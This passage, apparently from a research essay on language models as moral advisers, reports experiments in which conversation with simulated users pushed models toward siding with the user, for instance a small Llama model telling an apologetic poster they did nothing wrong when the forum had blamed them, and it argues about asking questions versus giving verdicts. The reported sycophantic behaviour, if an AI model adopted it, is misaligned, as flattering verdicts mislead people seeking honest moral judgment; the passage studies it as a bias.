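
By the end, conversation made the models less accurate when the forum had blamed the poster and more accurate when it hadn't. These effects largely cancelled out, so average error changed little for most models and rose clearly only for the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A benchmark that reported only average accuracy could therefore miss the bias almost entirely.

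The poster's style had no clear effect on the final verdicts, but it affected the models' replies. When the poster accepted blame, models pushed back against warranted blame in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for the other styles. In one case where the forum had blamed the poster, the smallest Llama model told an apologetic poster that they had done nothing wrong. A separate judge thought the evidence so far did not justify many of the supportive remarks, especially when the poster was defensive.

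It isn't clear what causes the bias. The active condition adds both the simulator's rewording and the model's own earlier replies, and either could favour the poster. The main comparison also pools all three styles, two of which add emotion or self-justification. The models date from 2024, and the larger ones did better, so much stronger models might improve further. But in a parallel test on medical cases, talking to simulated patients also made five of the seven models assign a lower probability to the correct level of urgency, even when the patients described their symptoms accurately. The two largest models showed no clear effect.

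The bias reduces the value of asking. Suppose the parent says the daughter is 15, but a friendly exchange leads the model to answer "not wrong" in a share $k$ of such conversations, although 75% of judges would say "wrong". Expected agreement after asking is then

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,[0.75(1-k) + 0.25k] = 0.875 - 0.25k$$

If $k$ is 0.4, agreement is 77.5%, and asking the question raises agreement by 15 percentage points instead of 25. If the model always takes the parent's side, agreement falls to 62.5%, the same as if it had never asked.

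Separating fact-collecting from judgment might help. After the parent has answered, the model could write a neutral summary and judge it in a fresh context, without the friendly exchange. The summary would have to preserve details that count against the parent. Nobody appears to have tested whether this approach works for moral advice.

### Objections to asking and to taking a position

A model can use questions to avoid answering. Someone who asks whether they wronged their daughter may get five questions and no verdict, which is tiring and may feel like an interrogation. But a question isn't evasive if the reply would change the model's answer. The model can show this by saying why it asks: "How old is she? I'd see this very differently if she were eight." If no reply would lead the model to commit itself, the question is a hedge, and the model should explain the difficulty instead.

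The cost term also limits how often a model should ask. In the worked example, once the daughter is likely enough to be a teenager that "wrong" is the best verdict, the benefit of asking her age equals the chance that she is 8. If the parent's story makes the model 95% sure that she is 15, asking gains only five points, so it isn't worthwhile if the cost is five or more.

The model can sometimes avoid the delay of asking a question by giving a verdict for each possible answer. "If she's a young child, most people would see nothing wrong; if she's fifteen, it's more serious" gives the parent something to use immediately. This works when one detail is missing and it has two or three possible values. Three missing details with three values each would require up to 27 verdicts, so asking a question would be more considerate to the user.

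A more philosophical objection is that choosing what to ask already favours a moral view. "How old is she?" implies that a child's claim to privacy grows with age. "Were you worried about her?" implies that a good motive could excuse the parent, and may prompt the parent to claim one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a related danger called normative smuggling, in which a model replaces the user's reasons with its own standards and presents the result as neutral. The paper's examples are of models settling the meaning of contested terms such as "hate speech", but a selective list of questions could have the same effect.

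The objection is right that no list of questions is neutral, but answering without asking is no better. A model that assumes the daughter is a teenager has also decided which facts matter, and the parent can't see that it has. A question at least lets the parent see the assumption and object to it. The model can reduce the bias by considering several widely held moral views and asking about any detail that would change the verdict under at least one of them. For example, it could ask whether the daughter knew that her parents might look at her phone, even if its own view puts little weight on consent. Some bias would remain, because someone still has to decide which views to include.

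Another risk of taking a position on a value conflict is that users may simply adopt it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that people are more likely to treat a friend's answer as something to think about and a model's confident prose as the final answer. They compare this with American law school rankings. Before the rankings became dominant, applicants visited campuses, compared the schools' missions and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. A ranking let them skip that work. A model's verdict could likewise let the parent skip thinking about how much privacy a 15-year-old should have. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) also discusses the risk that machines offering moral advice will leave people less skilled at moral judgment.

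A model that withholds its position can still steer people through which considerations it mentions and how much space it gives each one. If nearly everyone who knew the facts would condemn the parent, a balanced account of both sides would make the act look more defensible than it is. A parent who has thought about the problem for weeks may also want a definite view to test their reasoning against.

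So a model should say plainly when the considerations strongly favor one side. When people who agree on the facts are evenly divided, it should describe the conflict first and give its own view only if the asker wants it, along with the best argument against that view. Even then, one model may give the same view to a very large number of parents, who would have heard more varied opinions from their friends. Careful wording in each reply can't fix that, which is a good reason for models not to volunteer positions on evenly divided questions.
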